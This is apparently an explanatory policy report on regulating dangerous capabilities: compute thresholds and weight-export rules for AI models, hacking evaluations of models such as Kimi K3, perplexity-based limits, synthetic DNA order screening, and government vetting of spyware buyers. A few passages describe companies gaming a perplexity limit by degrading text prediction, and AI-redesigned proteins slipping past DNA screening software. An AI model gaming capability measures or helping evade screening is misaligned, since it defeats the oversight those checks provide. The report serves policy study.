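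The rate is uncertain. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would put the two-year figure anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. The data also stopped in 2023, and progress may have been faster since. A threefold annual fall fits one real case reasonably well. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 beat it on most public tests 21 months later with about a sixth of that, close to the predicted seventh.

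Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 100 times the computation a small group can afford, the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, and the group can buy 1.4 times as much computation each year for the same money. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 4.2 each year and closes in a little over three years.

Regulators therefore have reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Belfield expected it to rise, so that it would keep covering only the few largest models. That makes sense if regulators mainly worry about what the newest models might do. If they worry about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, and each year it will cover more developers, including smaller ones, until enforcement becomes impractical.

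The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, which should help it avoid the delays of the 1990s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests running a broad set of ability tests and adjusting the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. This would track progress in training methods, but it wouldn't account for models that get better answers by doing more computation when somebody uses them.

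### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It limited chip exports and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could mostly move weights among those countries without a licence.

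The rule did not control open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations. That exemption put the lower half of Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's test into law. As better open-weight models appeared, the controls would have narrowed without anyone revising the threshold, although someone would still have had to decide which of two models was more powerful.

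The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out whether officials could enforce the licence. The administration argued that the rule would stifle innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it singled out two models, much as the United States and Japan had singled out computers in 1984.

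### Testing ability directly

A government could avoid the problem of falling computation requirements by measuring what models can do. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gives some idea of how that would work for hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

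Because Kimi K3 is open-weight, governments could no longer control the capabilities it showed in testing that summer. It was already too late for a limit meant to stop models from breaking into weakly defended networks, though Kimi K3 rarely succeeded at this. A limit based on taking full control through browser flaws would still have been in time. The comparison is not quite fair to the closed models, because the testers switched off safeguards that would have made them less useful to ordinary customers for an attack.

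In June 2026 the US government ordered a classified benchmark of hacking ability for its reviews of frontier models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is set at the right level. The benchmark also doesn't measure biological or other dangers.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more general measure, under which AI companies would agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the yardstick they suggested, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

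To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities)^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

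More efficient training undermines a count of operations as a measure, but not perplexity, because a model that predicts text better scores better however little computation its training took. Perplexity also improves fairly smoothly as developers scale up their models, so they can often forecast it before training. But like MTOPS, it has the flaw of being a single number for every use. Two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in how well they can break into a network.

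Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI on the idea. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. A company close to a limit could make its model slightly worse at predicting text without making it worse at useful work. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at acting on its own while barely changing how well it predicts text.

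## Synthetic DNA: screening orders and customers

Computer export rules depended mainly on a machine's speed, whereas companies that make DNA to order check both the product and the buyer. The largest began doing so before any government required it. They compare each order with the DNA of dangerous organisms and question customers whose orders match. In November 2026 the US government decided to test this screening and penalise buyers who avoid it, but only in federally funded research. A large test in 2023 suggests that most companies' checks were easy to get past.

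### What the companies sell

A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, and the order of the units is its sequence. A customer uploads a sequence, and a company builds the strand and ships it. Short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from EBRC, an American research network. Laboratories use the DNA to develop medicines and crops. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, values the US market at $1.6 billion in 2024. Some laboratories instead buy a machine called a benchtop synthesiser and make DNA themselves.

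Governments have long restricted access to dangerous pathogens by guarding the samples. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the smallpox virus. But scientists have published the sequences of many dangerous viruses, so someone could in principle rebuild one from ordered DNA without a sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the industry's first steps to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2005 American government scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The next year the Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that did too little to vet the buyer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts this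 purchase among the early warnings.

Turning a piece of DNA into a working virus takes skill and equipment. Mehta and Hopkins still treat synthesis as the main chokepoint, because it is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is more cautious, pointing out that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*).

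### How a company handles an order

When a new customer orders a gene, the company first takes a name, email address, phone number, shipping address and employer. Staff compare the name with government watchlists, make sure the email address works and belongs to the stated employer, and look up the shipping address on a map. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes forms and instructions for these checks from IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva. None of the checks is very reliable. Many people share a name with someone on a watchlist, and in parts of sub-Saharan Africa scientists at well-known universities often write from private email accounts.

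Software then compares the order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. Under the American rules of 2024, companies were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides. A 1,000-nucleotide gene contains 801 overlapping stretches of that length. A match makes the order a "sequence of concern", but many matches are harmless because dangerous organisms and their harmless relatives share genes for ordinary functions such as metabolism. Some programs therefore sort matches by risk. UltraSEQ, from the research organisation Battelle, uses five levels.

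A person reviews the matches that remain. The review takes specialised knowledge, and an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge flagged sequences from several organisms and came away with "new appreciation for the other side".

If the sequence still looks worrying, the company may confirm the customer's identity by video call or from a government document, and it asks what the DNA is for. Customers often answer only "research purposes", according to Carter and colleagues. The IBBIS form therefore includes a request for the signature of a biosafety officer, the person who oversees an institution's work with dangerous organisms. If the officer signs, the company does not have to judge the project itself. Some highly regarded laboratories have no formal approval process, so for these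 the company looks for at least two other signs that the institution is genuine, such as legal registration or biosafety training.

If the answers don't satisfy the company, it should refuse the order and, where appropriate, report it to the authorities. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) explains that finding out whether the customer meant harm is the government's job, not the company's. The company also keeps a record, which could help investigators trace a purchase years later.

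For a long time, American companies screened orders and customers mostly by choice. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology, noted that no law required a company to act on a worrying order. Export law was the main exception. Companies in more than 50 countries need some screening to comply with it, but Beal and Alexanian point out that a company faces a penalty only if officials discover that it shipped dangerous DNA abroad without a licence.

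### The consortium's protocol

In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common set of checks, the Harmonized Screening Protocol. A shared standard makes it harder for a buyer to shop around for a company that doesn't screen orders or customers. The industry also wanted any government requirements to be well thought out.

Under the protocol, members screen sequences and customers, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* reproduces a consortium statement that members may supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to verified government, university and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research. That version of the protocol also ruled out sales to resellers, but the 2024 version allows them if the reseller agrees to identify the final user and show that it meets the same requirements.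 This may be realistic, because resellers serve whole countries that manufacturers do not reach directly, but the manufacturer then relies on a customer check it did not carry out.

The protocol also set a minimum length for screening, and in 2017 members were screening double-stranded DNA longer than 200 base pairs (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, 2017). That left out short strands, which now make up a growing share of sales.

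In *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, IGSC's founders claimed about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The trade magazine GEN counted 40 to 50 gene-synthesis companies worldwide at the time, so dozens of small ones shared the rest. The figure has been in use ever since, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that it comes from the consortium itself and that nobody knows what share of the world's synthetic DNA is screened. It also covers only genes, not short strands or benchtop machines.

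By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. Before joining, a company had to demonstrate that it could screen, but the consortium did not require a second test. Like other industry bodies that police their own members, it has no power over companies that do not join.

### Ten thousand alerts for one real case

Almost everyone who orders DNA is honest, which makes even accurate screening produce mostly false alarms. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose companies receive a million orders, one of which is malicious. The software has a 95 percent chance of flagging the malicious order and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

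false alarms = 999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

chance that a given alert is real = 0.95 ÷ (10,000 + 0.95) ≈ 1 in 10,500

A reviewer who spends half an hour on each alert gets through about 3,500 a year, and would see a real case roughly once every three years. Staying attentive for that long would be hard, and the true rate of malicious orders is probably much lower than this assumes. AI companies that scan their users' requests for signs of misuse have the same problem.

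The example also assumes a customer check that clears 98 percent of the honest customers and has an 80 percent chance of stopping the malicious one. Half an hour of a reviewer's time costs $30.

| Stage | Honest orders still under suspicion | Chance that the malicious order is still under suspicion | Staff cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 999,999 | – | – |
| After the sequence comparison | 10,000 | 95% | Close to zero |
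| After the customer check | 200 | 76% | $300,000 |

The customer check cuts the number of cases fifty-fold, to 200. About one in 260 of the remaining cases is real, so it becomes practical to investigate each one properly. If that takes a specialist a full day at $480, it adds $96,000 and brings the whole process to about 40 cents for each of the million orders. That is little for a gene that sells for around $100 but a lot for a short strand that sells for a few dollars. About 10,000 honest customers also have to wait, and the malicious buyer's chance of getting through rises from 5 to 24 percent, because a good cover story can now get a correct alert dismissed.

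More accurate software would save most of this money. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of orders, it would produce 1,000 alerts, and checking those customers would cost $30,000 in total. Cheaper checks would also help. Carter and colleagues cite an evaluation by Acelas and colleagues, who found that AI models with access to publication records and sanctions lists verified customers as accurately as human experts at about a tenth of the cost.

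The 80 percent figure is the least certain number in the example, since the most capable attackers may have the best credentials. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Someone in that position would pass almost any customer check. NSCEB did not expect screening to stop sophisticated actors. Screening is better suited to stopping people with bad intentions who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them.

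### Testing the screeners

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's research group at MIT tested the system, with the FBI's approval, by ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The group made some effort to disguise the pieces, and 36 of the companies shipped them. The orders were legal, and a company that recognised a fragment could have judged it harmless on its own. But the test covered the companies' staff as well as their software, and the result strongly suggests that the system as a whole failed. If screening had worked as the protocol describes, far more of the companies would have asked questions before shipping.

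A 2025 study in *Science*, by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, tested only the software. The researchers used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 versions with different sequences, then ran these through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them. After an update, they caught on average about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. The study shows that developers can close a gap quickly once someone finds it, though only if companies install the update.

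Tests like these are difficult to turn into a score for a whole company. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, from a consortium working group, describes the effort to build a common set of test sequences. Experts do not always agree on which sequences a program should flag, because biological risks are so varied and their definitions so ambiguous. Mehta and Hopkins therefore want standards that measure what a program can detect, instead of checking whether it contains the right list.

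### From guidance to a funding condition

The US health department published screening guidance in 2010, the first from any national government according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The department asked companies to check customers and to compare sequences with the official lists of dangerous pathogens. The guidance was voluntary, and it focused on whole genomes just as assembling them from fragments was becoming easier. In a 2023 revision, the department also asked resellers and customers to verify who receives sequences of concern, and asked makers of benchtop synthesizers to screen what their machines produce, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the office responsible for the guidance.

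In April 2024 the White House said that researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy their synthetic DNA from companies that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 2025 companies would check stretches of 200 nucleotides, and from October 2026 they would check stretches of 50 and look for short pieces that a customer could join together. Companies vouched for their own compliance. For example, Twist Bioscience (2024), one of the largest sellers, published a short signed statement that it screened orders and customers, reported suspicious ones and kept records.

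The framework rested on an AI order from President Biden. President Trump withdrew that order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with stronger enforcement. They missed that deadline by 15 months. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in June 2026, while the replacement was still overdue.

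### The rules in December 2026

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. It still works through federal funding, but a company's own assurance is no longer enough. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, will set standards and verify the screening programs, while the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers. An approved supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders to see whether the checks work.

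The policy also covers benchtop machines. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. This is tighter than a check at the time of sale because it applies each time somebody uses the machine. It doesn't apply to the many machines that laboratories already own. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, and 王 reports that Gronvall worries about misuse of these existing machines.

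The penalties apply to buyers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains that a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and that the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories order.

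The rules take full effect in October 2027. Esvelt welcomed them but objected that they leave out pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides and anyone without federal funding. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". A later president could also revise the policy, as Trump revised Biden's.

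Only Congress can cover the whole American market. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that a House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither has become law, and both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027. NTI is already asking for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

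| Place | Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Issued; in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | In Congress | Private buyers and their suppliers too |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Published; voluntary | Companies and their customers |
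| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Under consideration; adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |

The British guidance is stricter than the American framework of 2024 in one respect, since it recommends asking customers who order sequences of concern for government identity documents. But it does not make compliance a condition of funding. The European proposal goes furthest. National authorities would audit companies according to risk, and a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 5 percent of its annual worldwide revenue.

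### Does everyone have to screen?

Companies that screen say they are at a disadvantage if their competitors don't have to screen. They pay for software and reviewers, and they annoy honest customers with questions that another seller would not ask. The White House acknowledges in the preamble to the November policy that responsible companies have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market.

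Industries rarely ask for regulation, and large companies may have a second motive for doing so, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more orders than a small rival can. Mehta and Hopkins count this among the risks of a mandate. AEI finds the worry largely unpersuasive, since the market is competitive and fragmented, cheap screening tools are available, and regulators can tailor the requirements to different kinds of business. AEI is probably right about sequence screening, which a small company can get from an outside service, but its argument is less convincing for customer checks, which still take a lot of staff time.

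The disadvantage of screening can't be ruinous, because the consortium's members have screened since 2009 and still include some of the biggest sellers. But it may lead companies to screen less carefully. A company that loses customers whenever it asks questions has a reason to ask few of them, and 36 shipments out of 38 would be consistent with that. A law that only required every company to have a screening system would leave this incentive in place. The companies' argument therefore supports the test orders NIST plans to send more than it supports a mandate alone.

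Uniform rules also matter because a malicious buyer needs only one careless seller. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep buyers from knowing which companies would let an order through. At 80 percent, a buyer who picked a company at random would face screening four times in five, but one who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid it every time. The new public list of approved suppliers may make screening a little easier to avoid, since anyone can see which companies are not on it.

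American rules can affect some foreign sellers because buyers in the United States make 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, and a foreign company must screen if it wants federally funded customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules for the whole market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China has no national screening rules, though two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the consortium and say that they screen. Screening remains voluntary for a Chinese company that sells only to private customers in China.

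## Commercial spyware: vetting government buyers

The main vendors of phone spyware say they sell only to governments, so they usually know who their customers are. The danger is that a genuine police force or intelligence agency will use the spyware on journalists or political opponents. Vendors and the states that license their exports say they screen buyers for this risk, but they approved many customers who misused Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware. Outside researchers and technology companies found most of the publicly known misuse.

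### The vendors and their customers

Former intelligence officers founded some of the best-known vendors. Tal Dilian commanded a technology unit in Israeli military intelligence before founding Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. The founders of Paragon Solutions, which sells a tool called Graphite, include a former commander of Unit 8200 and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak. Hacking phones has become an attractive way for states to collect intelligence because phones now hold so much information (Chatham House, 2024).

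*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), an Atlantic Council report, mapped 435 entities in the spyware market across 42 countries. Only 49 were vendors, and the rest were investors, holding companies, suppliers and individuals. The Atlantic Council's 2025 update found more American investors, bringing their number to 31, the most from any country. Both editions describe a sample of the market, since many vendors avoid publicity and change their names.

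The British estimate of about 100 buying states is up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026), but British intelligence has not published the list. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, used public records to identify 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-searching equipment between 2011 and 2023. They classed 44 as autocracies. Firms based in Israel or connected to it supplied 56 of the 74, so Israel's export licence may cover a large part of the market.

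### How Poland bought and used Pegasus

In 2017 Poland's anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus, mostly with 25 million zloty (about $7 million) from a Justice Ministry fund for crime victims. The sale should have passed through several checks.

One check was NSO's own review of buyers. Under a policy the company published in 2019, staff rate the buyer's country on matters such as corruption and freedom of expression, look into the agency that wants the system, and send risky cases to a committee of managers. NSO said in 2021 that it had turned down more than $300 million of business for human rights reasons. The Polish sale came before this policy, but a country rating would probably not have stopped it, because Poland was a member of the European Union and NATO. NSO also had strong financial reasons to approve customers. A year's licence cost up to $6.8 million, according to court documents,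 and Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that the company had borrowed roughly $500 million.

NSO's contracts allow customers to use Pegasus only against serious crime and terrorism. Polish prosecutors counted 578 people whom three state services targeted between 2017 and 2022. Some were presumably ordinary criminal suspects, but one was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 election. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, found that someone had hacked his phone 33 times that year. Polish courts had to approve such surveillance, but officials did not tell the judges what kind of tool they would use.

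The last check is the vendor's power to cut off a customer's access. NSO told a European Parliament inquiry in 2022 that it had ended its contracts with two EU countries, which press reports identified as Poland and Hungary. By then Poland had used Pegasus for about four years.

A vendor can cut off an abusive customer only if it knows about the abuse. NSO has long said that only its customers operate Pegasus and that it can't see what they collect. When somebody complains, it asks the customer for the system's logs. On 2 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, wrote on X that the system's Israeli owner had "full access" to what the previous government had collected. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports that NSO did not respond to questions, and that prosecutors had announced charges against nine people the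 day before. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the servers that deliver the spyware and monitoring customers' systems. Either NSO could see whom its customers were targeting and could have stopped the abuse much sooner, or it had no independent way to know whether they were keeping to the contract.

Vendors have sometimes used their power to cut off customers. In 2020 NSO learned that agents of Dubai's ruler were hacking the phones of his former wife and her lawyers in London. It warned the targets and later ended the contract. Court documents unsealed in 2024 show that NSO had disconnected ten customers for abuse. Paragon ended its contract with Italian intelligence agencies after they declined its help in finding out whether someone had used its Graphite spyware on a journalist, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has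 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). By then WhatsApp had found about 90 Graphite targets in various countries.

### Israel's export licence

Under a 2007 law, an Israeli company needs one licence to market a defence product abroad and another to export it. An agency of the Defence Ministry decides whether to grant each licence, in consultation with the Foreign Ministry. The buyer signs a certificate stating how it will use the product.

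In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO customers had apparently selected. In November the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist. Later that month the Israeli press reported that the Defence Ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli hacking tools from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco were among those removed, and most of the remaining 37 were Western democracies. In December the ministry rewrote the buyer's certificate to state that expressing an opinion or criticising the state did not count as terrorism.

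The shorter list should have excluded many of the worst customers, but new cases of abuse have appeared. In October 2026 Citizen Lab announced that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. Otto (2026), in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*, reports that the attack needed no click from Đokić and was the second confirmed Pegasus infection in Serbia that year. The infection alone does not prove which government was responsible. Serbia was not among the 37 countries on the 2021 list, so either Israel has since loosened its rules, a permitted customer hacked a phone in Serbia, or Pegasus reached an unauthorized buyer.

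### Defining intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added to their shared export-control list the systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes data, changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They did not control the software itself, because the owner of an infected phone would then become an exporter by carrying the phone across a border.

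Security researchers objected that the entry also described their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw typically writes code to prove that an attacker could use it, then sends the details to the software's maker, often in another country. Read literally, the entry treated those details as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test a client's defences by breaking in also use much the same tools as criminals. The same problem arises with AI models that find and exploit software flaws.

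The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and because of the deemed-export rule, an engineer might have needed one to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and dropped the draft. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan's version of the rule applied.

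In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on equipment for operating spyware to "command and control", which covers directing the spyware once it is on a device. The United States adopted the narrower version in a rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

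The Wassenaar entry gives a government the legal means to refuse a sale but does not require it to. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it in 2016, after leaked company emails revealed sales to repressive governments. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although it copies the arrangement's lists into its own law.

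### American measures after the sale

From 2021 the United States tried to make the trade less profitable and more risky for vendors that had supplied abusive governments.

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklisting of NSO and its rival Candiru, November 2021 | Sales of American goods, software and technology to the two companies | The companies' own sales; foreign suppliers |
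| Executive Order 14093, March 2023 | Federal agencies' use of spyware that threatens US security or that foreign governments misuse | State and local police; tools that an agency certifies as acceptable |
| Visa bans, from February 2024 | Travel to the United States by people who misuse spyware or profit from the misuse | Their business elsewhere |
| Sanctions on Intellexa, March and September 2024 | Americans' dealings with the listed people and firms | Other vendors; successor companies that officials have not yet identified |

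Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that the listing carries a "presumption of denial", so an American supplier that asks for a licence should expect a refusal. The listing probably seriously damaged NSO. Investors valued the company at around $1 billion in 2019, and it sold for several tens of millions of dollars in 2025. Its debts, its lawsuits and the publicity around Pegasus also contributed to the fall in price.

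The sanctions on Intellexa were formally stricter, since they froze assets and barred most business with Americans, but they seem to have achieved less. Google's analysts found in December 2025 that Intellexa had evaded the restrictions and was still selling. On 30 December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven people it had listed. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* describes one of the three as a specialist in setting up offshore companies. An American official said that the three had distanced themselves from Intellexa. Five Democratic senators complained in a letter that the Treasury had neither explained the decision to Congress nor answered an earlier request for a briefing (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September 2026 three lawmakers from both parties asked the Treasury to sanction three hack-for-hire groups in India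 (Starks, 2026, *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire*).

### WhatsApp v. NSO

In May 2019 Pegasus customers used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to attack about 1,400 phones. WhatsApp fixed the flaw and sued NSO in California that October. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and state hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service, so the jury had to decide only the damages.

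In May 2025 the jury awarded $444,719 to compensate WhatsApp for its costs and about $167 million to punish NSO, roughly 376 times as much. In October Hamilton found the punishment excessive and limited it to nine times the compensation:

final judgment = $444,719 + (9 × $444,719) = $4,447,190

That is less than NSO charged some customers for a year's licence. The injunction Hamilton issued at the same time threatened the company much more. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes its terms, which bar NSO from building or selling anything that interacts with WhatsApp, or creating accounts there, without permission. NSO also had to destroy the code it had used. The company had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NSO has appealed against the liability ruling,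 the injunction and the damages, and Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction in the meantime.

WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026, alleging that NSO had begun breaking the order almost immediately. Its evidence was a statement from one investigator at its parent company, Meta, who had used technical traces to attribute 23 new accounts to NSO. WhatsApp would not describe the traces in detail, because NSO could then learn to avoid leaving them. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She ruled that WhatsApp had not supplied the "clear and convincing evidence" the law requires, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the order.

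Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 over a similar fear of exposing security information (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Injunctions against spyware companies are therefore hard to enforce, because victims often want to keep the best evidence of a violation secret. Courts can limit evidence to the judge and the other side's lawyers, but a platform may not trust them with methods it uses against every spyware vendor.

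### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and researchers together to address commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed a code of practice under which they would regulate the trade, control exports, check vendors before buying, and supervise their own agencies' use of the tools. The code is voluntary and has no inspectors. Israel, the most important licensing state, was not among the first signatories, so it had not made even a political commitment to follow the code.

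A Ukrainian study cited in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2026) found almost no evidence that the signatories have changed their behavior. It also counted spyware companies or their infrastructure in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Italy. A vendor's presence does not breach the code, and governments have had only a year or so to pass new laws. But several signatories, including Greece and Hungary, had spyware scandals before they signed, and none had to accept an outside check on its agencies.

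### American purchases and NSO's new owners

The United States is also a customer. The Drug Enforcement Administration was using Paragon's Graphite spyware by 2022, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2024, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. The Biden administration stopped the work within weeks to check whether it complied with Executive Order 14093, and the Trump administration restarted it in August 2025.

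On 1 April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress in a letter that the agency was using spyware against drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations, in compliance with the executive order. Michigan Public (2026) took the letter as ICE's first sign that it was using Graphite. But in May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon, whose contract had closed in January, and would not say whether the agency had another vendor. In a July letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), Senator Gary Peters asked ICE how often it had used Graphite on Americans and noted that committee staff had been waiting since December 2025 for a substantive answer. The order is still in force, but it relies on agencies to certify their own purchases, and Congress has struggled to find out how they do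 it.

NSO hopes to sell in America too. A group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy the company in October 2025, and David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became its chairman. The chief executive and the last of the founders have since left. The company says Israel's Defence Ministry still supervises it, according to heise's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*. SpyLedger's *Mercenary spyware* records that NSO was still on the trade blacklist in June 2026. The Treasury had never sanctioned it.

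Tech Policy Press suggests that moving NSO's corporate base to the United States could make the blacklisting redundant, because the list applies to foreign companies. Critics see NSO's new transparency report as part of its campaign to leave the list, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*. Unlike NSO's earlier reports, the new one omits the number of customers the company had rejected or cut off.

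### Licensing for diplomatic gain

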